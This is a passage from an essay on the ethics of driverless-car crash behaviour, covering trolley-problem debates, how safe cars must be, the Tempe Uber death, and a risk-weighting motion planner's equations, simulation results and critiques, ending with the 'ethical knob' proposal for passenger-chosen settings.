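Lucifora and colleagues describe the emergency reactions as mainly utilitarian, meaning that they aimed at the fewest deaths. This seems to read too much into them, because anyone who simply braked in a straight line would also have hit the child, and the researchers acknowledge that swerving could have made the driver lose control. Before the second scene, the experimenter told participants that they had reacted instinctively in the first, which may have encouraged them to answer differently. The sample was also small and unusual, with 84 students from one Italian university, 74 of them women.

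The experiment supports the narrower claim that people's reflexes are a poor guide to what they would choose on reflection. But it offers little evidence that forethought produces better reasons. An impression that some pedestrians belong together is a weak basis for a rule that will run in every car, so an ethics committee would first have to decide which considerations to exclude.

### Victims nobody can name

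An identified life is the life of a particular person who the decision-maker knows is in danger. A statistical life is one that somebody in a large group will lose, though nobody yet knows who. The driver in the simulator sees an identified child, whereas an engineer writing a braking rule knows only that cars following it will hit some number of children over many millions of journeys.

People can make a rule more calmly when they don't know who its victims will be, perhaps with good reason. Giannini (2023) reports in *Navigating the Grey Area* that a German government ethics commission compared crash programming to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few of the people who receive it. Nobody knows in advance who they will be, and everyone has an interest in reducing the overall risk of infection, so each person has a reason to accept vaccination.

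Whether the vaccination argument carries over to cars depends on who benefits. Suppose cars kill 20 people a year in a population of one million, and a new crash rule would reduce that to 12. If everyone's risk falls from 20 to 12 in a million, everyone has a reason to accept the rule. But the rule might instead reduce deaths among passengers from 15 to 2 while raising deaths among cyclists from 5 to 10. The total is still 12, but cyclists who never travel by car face twice the risk. Goodall (2014) similarly points out in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that society might reject an overall gain in safety if more cyclists died. The vaccination argument fails for these cyclists because they take on extra risk so that other people can be safer.

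The Pinto case suggests that engineers can wrong people they have never heard of. Ford's engineers couldn't have known who would be in the car when the tank exploded, but the jury still held the company liable to the people injured. The engineers knew that somebody would be in the car, and that was enough to give that person a claim to reasonable care. A rule that sends cars onto the pavement likewise affects everybody who might be standing there, even if the engineers can't name any of them.

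The harder case is a rule that was fair to everyone beforehand. If a cyclist dies under a rule that had lowered everyone's risk, including hers, one view is that she has no complaint, because she had good reason to accept the rule and was unlucky. The opposing view is that her complaint is about her death, rather than the small risk of it she faced beforehand.

Tessman's point about the uniqueness of persons supports her complaint. If she is right, the eight people whom the rule saves don't make up for the twelve it fails to save, and it makes no difference that the engineers never learned their names. Legislators might still be right to adopt the rule, but they shouldn't conclude that nobody will have a claim against it just because they don't know who the victims will be.

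### How safe is safe enough

A crash rule is a second-order determination because it affects who gets hurt. Calabresi's parable of the deity who asks for 1,000 lives a year is about the first-order determination of how many deaths to accept. With driverless cars, unlike ordinary ones, societies can consider that question in advance, since a legislature can decide how safe the cars must be before they share the road.

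Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on the law of automated driving, calls crash dilemmas overhyped in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015). He considers the fundamental ethical question to be "How safe is safe enough?" Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year. Automation could eventually reduce that number, but the cars will make mistakes along the way, and some will be fatal.

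Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, the deity's figure. Driverless cars that would kill 900 a year are available now, and better ones that would kill 500 will be ready in five years. If the legislature lets the first model replace human drivers immediately, 500 fewer people will die before the better cars arrive. Waiting looks indefensible, provided that early use doesn't slow down the improvements.

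But some of the 900 people killed would not have been among the 1,000. A car that is never drunk but sometimes fails to recognise a pedestrian would save many people whom drunk drivers now kill, and would kill some whom a sober driver would have seen. The legislature would therefore be changing who dies as well as how many. It may well be right to do so, but it can't treat the decision as simply saving 100 people a year.

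The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the figure of 900. Goodall's article on crashes reports a calculation by Smith of how much driving would establish that automated cars are safer than human drivers. American vehicles were involved in one fatal crash for roughly every 65 million miles they travelled. If an automated fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving $m$ million miles without a fatal crash would be

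$$e^{-m/65}.$$

That chance falls to 1 percent when $m = 65 \ln 100$, or about 300. So a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before anyone could be 99 percent confident that its fatal crash rate was lower than that of human drivers. Crashes of every kind are far more common, so 725,000 crash-free miles would be enough for the same confidence about the overall crash rate.

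Google's test cars had covered 435,000 miles by April 2013, with drivers on board ready to intervene. Fleets have since driven much farther. But firm evidence about deaths requires 300 million miles of driving, so a legislature can't get it until a great many cars are already on public roads, where everyone takes part in the test. Regulators can look at injuries sooner because they are more common, though a car that causes fewer minor injuries won't necessarily cause fewer deaths.

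Research on crash ethics might lead to more deaths if it delays driverless cars that would save lives. Goodall calls this perhaps the strongest argument against such research. One of his replies is that people don't judge all deaths alike. They tend to overrate the danger of a nuclear meltdown, for instance, and underrate the danger of traffic. If driverless cars behaved in ways the public found intolerable, people might reject them, and the lives the cars could have saved would be lost anyway.

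### Whether crash dilemmas ever happen

Smith's complaint applies to the whole comparison with trolleys. Nyholm (2023) notes in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that philosophers disagree about whether the comparison is useful. Some of the disagreement is about facts. Smith thinks careful driving will usually prevent dilemmas, because bad decisions by human drivers, such as speeding or texting, contribute to most crashes today.

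Goodall argues that even a perfect car will sometimes crash. Roboticists call a situation in which every possible movement ends in a collision an "inevitable collision state", and no car can be sure of avoiding one while it shares the road with people and animals whose behaviour it can't predict. In his main example, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can go off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course, but otherwise leads to a worse collision than hitting the bus head-on.

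Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, summarizes the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's objection to such examples. A car moving slowly enough to choose whom to hit can probably avoid the dilemma, while a car moving fast enough to be in one probably lacks the control to choose. Rough stopping distances illustrate this. Goodall says a passenger car takes three seconds to stop from 100 km/h, so it would travel about 42 metres under steady braking. From 30 km/h, the same braking would stop it in less than 4 metres. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead, the slow car stops in time, but the fast one has very little time to do anything.

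The objection works best when the danger comes from the car's own speed. Goodall also describes a car waiting at a traffic light while a distracted lorry driver approaches from behind. Suppose we change his example by putting the car at the front of the queue, with people on the crossing ahead. Rolling forward would reduce the impact on its passengers but endanger the people on the crossing. This dilemma arises even though the car is standing still and fully under control. Such cases may be very rare, but Himmelreich's argument doesn't show that they are impossible.

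### What a trolley case can teach an engineer

Even if dilemmas occur, they won't look much like trolley cases. Foot's driver makes one choice and knows what will follow from it. Roff (2018) explains in *The folly of trolleys* that a driverless car instead makes a continuous series of choices, and calculates with probabilities because its sensors give it an incomplete picture. Roff adds that engineers would have to train a learning system on a dilemma hundreds or thousands of times, but couldn't do so without already knowing the right answer. Smith therefore suggests weighting some general rules for emergencies, such as slowing down, avoiding people, and staying in lane, though he accepts that these will sometimes fail.

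Keeling replies that trolley cases were never meant to be programming tools. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law still helps explain how real gases behave. In the same way, an unrealistic case can isolate one feature of an action and show whether it matters morally.

Keeling's own example concerns the view that a car should aim only to minimise harm. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If an automated car brakes, the motorcycle will kill several pedestrians. The car can save them by accelerating into the motorcyclist, but this will kill him. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, although more people will die. If he is right, it matters whether a car does harm or merely allows it, and a program that only counts casualties ignores this difference.

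In his view, such findings remain relevant when outcomes are uncertain. To compare two risky manoeuvres, a program needs the probability of each outcome and a measure of how bad it would be. Sensors and statistics help estimate the probabilities, but they can't determine whether killing someone is worse than letting someone die. That question is the same whether or not the outcome is certain.

I think Keeling's reply succeeds against the claim that trolley cases are useless, but it does rely on a debatable assumption.

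A rule of minimizing expected deaths treats a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a bystander as one hundredth as bad as killing her. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be endangered might instead set a limit on the risk, regardless of the expected number of deaths.

In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends accept that trolley cases can support moral principles, but deny that engineers should design cars to follow the verdicts. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to devote half of the training data to unavoidable crashes. The other objects that this would make the car worse at ordinary driving and might even get it into such crashes more often.

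The second programmer could be right. Suppose the extra training saved 2 lives a year in dilemmas but caused 5 more deaths in ordinary traffic. Designers following a principle of saving the most lives would reject that training, even though their car might then occasionally hit five people instead of one. The conflict is less serious if engineers can add a separate written rule for emergencies without retraining the rest of the system. Basl and Behrends have a stronger case when they say that designers choose for the whole range of driving, and that a decision about one situation can affect the others.

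In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) criticises researchers who use dilemmas as benchmarks, scoring a program by how often it agrees with the majority in a survey. He calls this a category mistake. A dilemma has no right answer by design, so the score measures agreement with public opinion, not how ethical the program is. This criticism doesn't apply to Keeling's use of trolley cases, because LaCroix thinks philosophers can learn from such cases which features of a situation change people's intuitions.

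Himmelreich would rather look at mundane situations, such as a car approaching a crosswalk, and he thinks that a city or society has to agree on how to handle them. These situations are so common that they can matter more than any dilemma. Suppose a fleet passes crossings a billion times a year, with a 3 in 100 million chance of killing somebody each time, which comes to 30 deaths a year. If slowing down reduces the chance to 1 in 100 million, it saves 20 lives a year and delays every passenger by a few seconds per crossing. The engineers who set the approach speed are deciding how many deaths to accept for the sake of convenience, as in Calabresi's parable, even though nobody has to choose between two people in the path of a car.

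Calabresi and Al Mureden's argument holds even if crash dilemmas are rare, as long as people decide in advance how a car will behave and can foresee that some of those decisions will lead to deaths. Choosing a car's approach speed fits that description better than the trolley problem does, and legislators have long set speed limits for human drivers.

### A death in Tempe

In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. According to LaCroix, the system apparently kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "person" or "other object". Its software also did not account for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

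In this collision, the car had to brake in time, not choose between Herzberg and somebody else. A better answer to the trolley problem would not have helped her, which supports Smith and Roff. One death can't show how often real dilemmas occur, but this one shows that a car can kill because it fails to recognise what is in front of it, before any question of whom to save comes up.

Even so, the outcome depended partly on a choice made in advance. People cross streets away from crosswalks every day, and software that makes no allowance for them puts them all at greater risk. The developers owed Herzberg better protection even though they didn't know she would be one of those people. Giannini reports that the person on board the vehicle faced a charge of negligent homicide, although the omission in the software predated the journey.

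## How a vehicle divides risk among people

A program called the motion planner decides where a driverless car will go over the next few seconds. It runs all the time, in light traffic as well as in emergencies, and each path it could choose exposes the people nearby to slightly different risks. In 2014 Goodall sketched a simple way to compare paths. For each path, the planner would multiply the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

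Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) of the Technical University of Munich built a planner around this idea and published its code. Their paper, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, uses equations to state the moral choices that are implicit in other planners.

### From sensors to a path

The car first has to find the road users around it and estimate how fast they are moving. The Uber car in Tempe failed at this stage.

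Next the planner predicts where other road users will go, as Geisslinger (2024) details in his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*. A neural network takes in up to two seconds of each road user's past movement, the movements of their neighbours, and a map of the lanes. For every tenth of a second ahead, it produces a most likely position and a bell-shaped distribution around it. The planner compares that distribution with the car's own intended position to calculate the probability of a collision.

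The planner generates two-second candidate paths by combining several sideways positions with several target speeds. It then sorts the paths into four levels: those the car can't physically drive, those that run into a predicted collision, those that exceed a limit on risk, and valid ones. It scores only the paths in the best non-empty level, picks the one with the lowest score, and starts again a tenth of a second later. A two-second emergency therefore involves about twenty choices.

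### Putting a number on risk

Geisslinger and colleagues define the risk to a person as

$$R = p \times H,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a collision and $H$ is the harm it would do her, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 2 percent chance of a collision with harm 0.5 is a risk of 0.01.

The estimate of harm starts from physics. When A and B collide at speeds $v_A$ and $v_B$, with an angle $\alpha$ between their directions of travel, their speed relative to each other is

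$$u = \sqrt{v_B^2 + v_A^2 - 2\cos(\alpha)\,v_A v_B}.$$

The lighter of the two undergoes most of this as a sudden change in velocity. If their masses are $m_A$ and $m_B$, the change for A is

$$\Delta v_A = u \times \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}.$$

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 36 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, her speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h, so she faces nearly all the danger.

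A second formula converts the change in velocity into harm:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}.$$

The team fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. The term $c_{\text{area}}$ reflects which part of a vehicle is hit. The harm $H$ is the estimated probability of an injury of at least grade 3 on a standard medical scale that runs up to 6. At the same change in velocity, the model estimates higher harm for a cyclist than for someone in a car.

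Fitting a curve to crash records raises moral questions. The records show that a blow to the driver's side is worse than the same blow to the passenger's side, simply because the driver's seat is always occupied. A planner that used this pattern would learn to hit other cars on the passenger's side, at the expense of any passenger sitting there. The team therefore weighted the two sides equally. It also left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and sex, whose use regulators restrict in any case. It used a single threshold for serious injury to avoid specifying how much worse death is than a lifelong disability.

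The planner also simplifies how risk changes over time. The chance of hitting a particular cyclist varies along a two-second path, but the planner uses the highest momentary risk as the risk of the whole path. This is reasonable if the moments all belong to one possible collision, but it understates the danger of staying close to someone for a long time.

### The cost function

Each path now has a list of risks, one for each person, and the planner has to turn the list into a single score. Geisslinger's thesis writes the score for $n$ road users as

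$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R,$$

where lower is better and the weights $w$ set the importance of each principle. The four terms are

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i, \qquad J_E = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|}{n(n-1)/2},$$

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i.$$

$J_B$ is the average risk, so a planner that used it alone would choose the path with the least total risk. $J_E$ is the average gap between two people's risks and represents equality. $J_M$ gives priority to the worst-off, meaning the person who would be most badly injured in a collision, regardless of how likely that collision is. The exponent $\gamma$, which is at least 1, shrinks this term so that it doesn't dominate the others.

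$J_R$ represents responsibility. Each road user has a number $r_i$, from 0 up to but not including 1, for how far she is responsible for the danger. Putting $J_B$ and $J_R$ together gives

$$\frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i (1 - r_i) R_i.$$

The risk to a person with $r_i = 0.5$ therefore counts half as much as usual in the total. Because $r_i$ never reaches 1, her risk always adds to the total, so endangering her never improves this term.

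The fifth principle, a maximum acceptable risk, filters the possible paths before the planner scores them. If any paths stay below the limit, the planner must choose among them, weighing risk against comfort and progress. If none do, it scores the paths on risk alone.

Geisslinger shows why the filter matters with the example of a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit on risk, the planner overtakes because the penalty for driving below the target speed outweighs the risk, but with a limit of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter. The example also shows a drawback of adding risk to other penalties, since the planner accepts more risk to overtake the further the car falls below its target speed.

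### Three paths past a cyclist

The principles can disagree even when only two people are at risk. Suppose a car has three paths open to it, with these risks for its occupant and for a cyclist:

| Path | Occupant | Cyclist | Total | Largest risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

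A rule that minimizes total risk selects A. A rule that minimizes the largest individual risk selects B. A rule that equalizes risk selects C, although C is worse than B for both people.

The choice between A and B involves a real conflict. Moving from A to B lowers the cyclist's risk by 0.02 and raises the occupant's by 0.04. Somebody who cares only about the number of injuries will prefer A, but somebody who thinks the occupant should carry more of the danger, since the trip is for his benefit, may prefer B. Path C is harder to defend because it makes the two risks equal by raising both, which leaves nobody better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Geisslinger gives a more extreme case, in which following the equality rule means choosing certain injury of the gravest possible kind to two people over a 10 percent chance of a slight injury to one of them.

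He and his colleagues combine the principles partly to prevent such results, but this doesn't always prevent them. Suppose the worst possible injury is the same on all three paths and nobody is responsible for the danger, so that only $J_B$ and $J_E$ differ. With all weights set to 1, path B scores $0.065 + 0.03 = 0.095$ and path C scores $0.09$, so the planner picks C.

The same problem can arise with other numbers. Raising the safest person's risk by a small amount $\delta$ adds $w_B\delta/n$ to the score through the average risk and subtracts $2w_E\delta/n$ through the gaps between people. So whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$, the planner can lower, and so improve, its score by raising one person's risk without reducing anyone else's. Geisslinger and colleagues ran their first simulations with equal weights, which meet this condition. The thesis uses weights from an online survey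 (0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off), and with these the planner picks B.

Their term for the worst-off also differs from the rule used to pick B in the table, because it depends only on the severity of harm, not its probability. Suppose the cyclist's 0.08 on path B is a 10 percent chance of harm 0.8, her 0.10 on path A is a 12.5 percent chance of the same harm, and both people's 0.09 on path C is a 30 percent chance of harm 0.3. A planner that considered only the gravest injury would choose C, where collisions are three times as likely as on B but much milder. Some people would find that sensible, but the same reasoning can also make a car accept a near-certain moderate injury to avoid a very remote chance of a severe one.

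### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from Europe, the United States and China. Some scenes came from recordings, and others were hand-made to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk, and with a standard planner that ignored risk. For each planner, they looked at the 100 highest risks it produced. The ethical planner exposed its own occupants to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less.

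The thesis repeats the comparison with the survey weights and adds planners that follow a single principle. It reports the total harm across all scenes from collisions that actually happened in the simulation. The "everyone else" column includes pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | Own car | Everyone else | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
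| Equality | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Taking risk into account at all made the biggest difference. Even the selfish planner cut total harm nearly in half compared with the standard planner, and other road users benefited more than the car's own occupants. When a car avoids a collision to protect its occupants, it also protects the other people who would have been involved.

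Switching from the selfish planner to the combined one reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 1.91, or more than half. Harm to the car's occupants rose by 0.51, while harm to the remaining road users, mostly people in other vehicles, rose by 1.07, from 3.16 to 4.23. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car itself, but most of the added harm fell on people who hadn't chosen to ride in the ethical car.

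Combining the principles also achieved little more than minimising total risk alone. It reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by a further 0.08 but added 0.31 to the total. This is probably because the harm model already assigns higher values to unprotected people, so a planner that minimises total risk tends to keep the vehicle away from them. Equality alone protected them best but raised total harm by more than a third, as one would expect from the levelling-down objection. Priority for the worst-off did almost as badly as ignoring risk.

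Adding the limit on risk helped more than adjusting the weights. With a limit of one in 100,000, the combined planner's total fell from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter limit of one in a million raised it to 12.73, probably because the simulated traffic followed fixed tracks and would drive into a car that had slowed or stopped.

That fixed traffic is the main weakness of the tests, since real drivers brake for a car in front of them. The team also had to leave out the responsibility principle, because it makes no sense to hold a road user responsible for avoiding a crash if the simulation doesn't let her react. The scenes were also far more dangerous than ordinary traffic. The totals include few collisions, so the gap of 0.33 between the combined and selfish planners could easily be noise. The larger gap for pedestrians and cyclists is better evidence because it appears in both the calculated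 risks and the collisions.

### Objections and a different measure of risk

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner. The engineers Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) summarise the published objection in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. They write that the planner takes some principles out of their context, and that these principles directly oppose each other in certain situations.

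The complaint about context applies to the term for the worst-off. Geisslinger and colleagues trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, who meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, where the worst-off are people whose whole lives go badly. In the planner, the worst-off person is whoever would be hurt most in one possible collision, and she may be rich, healthy and very unlikely to be hit. The objection that the principles oppose each other is weaker, because weights exist to settle such conflicts. But in a weighted sum, a big enough gain on one principle can outweigh a loss on any other. Anyone who agrees with Tessman that certain requirements are non-negotiable will reject that, whatever the weights.

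Tolksdorf and colleagues object that Geisslinger's planner calculates every risk from the car's point of view, although two road users can face different risks from the same encounter. One may suffer worse injuries, as when a car hits a cyclist, or know less about the situation, as when a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot. The criticism is correct about differences in knowledge but seems mistaken about severity, since the Munich harm model calculates harm separately for each party based on mass and protection.

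Their planner estimates how uncertain other people are about what the car will do, and counts that uncertainty as part of their risk. They simulated 683 scenes at junctions, at merges and on a motorway, with the planner counting only the car's own risk, only other people's risk, or the average of the two. Compared with counting only the car's own risk, averaging raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. Counting only other people's risk gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in so much danger.

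In one scene the car has to merge into a line of traffic. Much like a considerate human driver, it speeds up and takes a narrow gap if the other drivers can predict its movements well, and otherwise slows down and takes a wider gap further back.

A collision between two people either happens or doesn't, so the extra risk from the other driver's point of view reflects what she doesn't know. It is still worth counting, because a surprised driver may swerve and because frightening people is bad in itself. The simulation can't confirm the safety benefit, because its traffic never reacted to the car and the researchers assigned the other drivers' uncertainty by hand. Some of the reported fall in risk may therefore reflect fewer surprises but not fewer injuries.

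### Rules that avoid weighing people

A carmaker might prefer not to assign weights to people. The simplest alternative is for the car to brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane. Everyone can understand this rule, other road users can anticipate it, and the car never steers towards anybody. But it rules out useful manoeuvres. Goodall points out that at highway speeds a car often does better to brake and swerve together, and occasionally to swerve and accelerate. A car that always stays in its lane could have a crash it would have avoided by moving into an empty one.

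The Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes and his colleague Sarah Thornton proposed that a car should put avoiding pedestrians and cyclists ahead of avoiding other vehicles, and avoiding vehicles ahead of avoiding objects. A strict ranking like this can lead to bad choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a car can brake and have a mild collision with a van, or accelerate and have a 1 percent chance of missing the van and a 99 percent chance of hitting it hard. A strict rule to avoid hitting vehicles would require the car to accelerate, because braking makes a collision certain.

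Gerdes and colleagues also start from the duty of care that the law already imposes on drivers. On this approach, a car owes reasonable care to each road user, including those who break the rules, and it may not protect one person by breaching its duty to another. If an oncoming van drifts across the centre line while a cyclist rides in her own lane to the car's right, the car should brake and move over as far as its own lane allows, but it may not drive into the cyclist to escape the van. A planner that minimised total risk might drive into her if a head-on crash threatened several people. The rule resembles Lawlor's view that a car should swerve only when this puts nobody else at risk.

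Geisslinger's responsibility term uses similar legal facts for a different purpose. The planner calculates the area a road user could reach both physically and lawfully. If a possible collision lies outside that area, the planner treats that person as partly responsible and gives less weight to their risk. Elaine Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk, so such a planner could have discounted her risk. The discount applies even when nobody else is in danger, because the planner also weighs risk against speed and comfort. Giving her risk less weight makes the car less likely to slow down, at least until the risk reaches the acceptable limit. Under a duty of care, she would have been fully entitled to have the car brake for her, but not to have it swerve into someone else.

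Geisslinger and colleagues defend the discount as fair, and as a deterrent to pedestrians who might step out because they know the car will stop. They admit that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is fleeing danger, and that a planner can't be expected to tell them apart. The same problem arises with a child who runs after a ball. Unless the car can recognise such cases, the duty of care seems the better rule for people on foot.

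The rule still requires numbers. Every manoeuvre carries some risk, so a car that may swerve only when the next lane is clear needs a threshold for how sure it must be. If the threshold is 99 percent, the car will sometimes hit a motorcyclist while avoiding a van. If it is 99.999 percent, the car will hit the van in many cases where the lane was empty. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the choice divides risk between the motorcyclist and the car's occupants. The planner also needs a reason to prefer one path when several satisfy the rule, as A and B from the table do if both keep the car in its lane at a lawful distance from the cyclist.

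### Lane position and speed

The distance a car keeps from a cyclist divides risk on every trip, even before anyone is in danger. The Munich university's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence makes this point about braking and following distance in *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*. Geisslinger gives the example of a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving left increases the danger to the car's occupants, and moving right increases the danger to the cyclist.

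A few invented figures show how a fleet could shift risk without anybody noticing. Suppose its cars collide with trucks 40 times a year and with cyclists 10 times, with an average harm of 0.1 to the occupant in a truck collision and 0.6 to the cyclist in a bicycle collision. The total harm is

$$40 \times 0.1 + 10 \times 0.6 = 10.$$

The company now moves its cars 20 centimetres to the right. Collisions with trucks fall to 20 and collisions with cyclists rise to 20. The fleet has 40 crashes a year instead of 50, and its passengers are twice as safe. But total harm has risen to

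$$20 \times 0.1 + 20 \times 0.6 = 14,$$

and cyclists bear 12 of it, up from 6. A company that judged its software by the number of crashes would count this as progress.

Driving more slowly mainly reduces the total harm, because a slower car usually does less harm to everyone in a collision, but it also makes trips longer. In Calabresi and Bobbitt's terms, choosing a speed is closer to a first-order determination, about how much risk to accept overall, while choosing a position in the lane is closer to a second-order one, about who bears that risk. The separation isn't perfect, because a car that drives much more slowly than the traffic around it is more likely to be hit from behind.

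Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners usually drove almost identically in any one scene, and that the difference appeared only over many scenes. A cyclist therefore cannot tell which kind of planner a passing car uses.

### Weights that nobody wrote

An inspector can read $w_E = 0.12$ in the code of a planner like Geisslinger's, but many newer driving systems have no such line. Companies such as Tesla and Wayve have built systems around a large neural network that takes in camera images and directly produces a path or steering commands, an approach called end-to-end learning. Developers train the network largely on recordings of human driving, adjusting its internal connections until its output resembles what the drivers did. They may then refine it in simulation, rewarding good driving and penalising collisions.

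Such a network still divides risk. If the drivers in the recordings edged towards cyclists whenever a truck was alongside, the network will probably do so too. The developers influence this when they decide which drivers to learn from, which clips to discard and how heavily to penalise hitting a pedestrian compared with hitting a van. But no single decision sets how much weight the cyclist's safety gets, and retraining the network for an unrelated reason, such as smoother parking, could change how close it passes her.

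Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that engineers can verify a system with explicit ethical rules before anyone uses it. But general principles are abstract, so engineers have to reduce each one to a single narrow interpretation before a machine can apply it. Geisslinger's harm scale is an example of such a reduction. His planner also isn't purely rule-based, since a neural network supplies its predictions. If that network predicts cyclists less accurately than cars, cyclists will get worse protection even though the written weights treat everyone alike.

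Testers can measure a learned system's trade-offs without looking inside it. The most direct way is to run the same scene twice with one change. The car passes a cyclist on an otherwise empty road, then passes her again with a truck on the car's other side, and the tester records how much closer the car comes to her. Passing distance is a more convenient measure than crashes because every run yields a figure. If the distance normally varies with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, about 250 runs of each version give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average shift of 5 centimetres.

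A tester can also apply an outside measure of risk to whatever the car does. Tolksdorf and colleagues did this in their simulations by recording every kind of risk, whichever one the planner was minimising. The calculation needs only the positions and speeds of the road users, so it would also work for a learned system.

It is even possible to work out which weights would explain a car's choices. Geisslinger's survey does this for people. It asks them to choose between pairs of risk distributions, treats each answer as an inequality, and looks for weights that satisfy as many of the inequalities as possible. Nobody seems to have a strong reason not to put similar questions to a car, in the form of driving scenes. Take the three paths again, with the gravest possible injury the same on each and nobody responsible. If the car takes B when it could have taken A, then

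$$0.065\,w_B + 0.03\,w_E < 0.055\,w_B + 0.09\,w_E,$$

so $w_E$ is more than one sixth of $w_B$. If it also takes B over C, $w_E$ is less than five sixths of $w_B$. More scenes would narrow the range. If no weights fit the car's choices, that is useful to know too, because it means that the system trades one person's safety against another's in an inconsistent way, or according to something the tester hasn't thought of.

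The inferred weights depend on the tester's own model of risk, and the tester can mistake poor perception for a preference. A car that passes too close to cyclists in dark clothing may put little weight on their safety, or it may detect them late. Testing the car with only a cyclist on the road helps to separate these explanations. If the car gives her plenty of room when nothing else is near, and much less when a truck appears, it has probably detected her both times and is putting her at more risk to protect its occupants. If it passes too close even when she is alone on the road, the developers should check its perception first.

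## Owners, lotteries and public opinion as sources of the rule

Testing may show how a car weighs its passengers against a cyclist, but not who had the right to choose those weights. Legislators are the obvious candidates. Calabresi and Bobbitt's other procedures suggest three alternatives: each owner could choose, much as in a market; the car could draw lots; or carmakers could follow what most people already think, which is close to custom.

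### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a knob that lets the passenger choose how much weight the car gives its occupants relative to other people. The knob has three positions. An altruistic car always sacrifices its passengers to save others, and an egoistic car always sacrifices others to save its passengers. An impartial car gives every life the same weight and minimises deaths, using a default or a random choice to break ties.

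Contissa and colleagues defend the knob mainly on legal grounds. Suppose a car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and kill its passenger. A human driver who stayed on course could plead necessity, because he was saving his own life. An engineer who programmed the car to stay on course was never in danger, and some legal systems would not let him choose between two innocent people. A passenger who sets the knob has his own life at stake, as the driver did, so they think the defence may apply to him, though he might still have to pay damages. The manufacturer would have roughly the same liability as for an ordinary car. People might also accept driverless cars more readily if they could choose settings that matched their own convictions.

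The legal argument is weak where it relies on necessity. As Contissa and colleagues describe it, necessity requires a present danger, and a passenger who sets the knob before a trip isn't in danger yet. They accept that choosing in advance removes another of the driver's excuses, that he merely let the car continue and did not steer it into anyone. It is hard to see why choosing in advance should not rule out necessity too, and Calabresi and Al Mureden think it does.

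The knob also leaves some crashes for someone other than the owner to decide. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one bystander, and its passenger is safe either way, Contissa and colleagues say that the setting is irrelevant and the car should minimise deaths. An owner who believes that a car should never swerve into a bystander can't choose that rule.

Real manoeuvres involve risks more often than certain deaths, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns continuously. The passenger chooses a weight $x$ between 0 and 1 for his own life, which leaves $1-x$ for another person's. If swerving would kill him with probability $p$, and staying on course would kill a pedestrian with probability $q$, the car swerves when

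$$x\,p < (1-x)\,q.$$

In their example $x$ is 0.6, $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.9. The two sides come to 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves and puts its passenger at risk. If $q$ falls to 0.7, the right-hand side drops to 0.28 and the car stays on course, although an impartial car would still swerve. The result also depends on the number of people at risk. With four passengers and two pedestrians, the original 0.30 and 0.36 become 1.20 and 0.72, and the car again stays on course.

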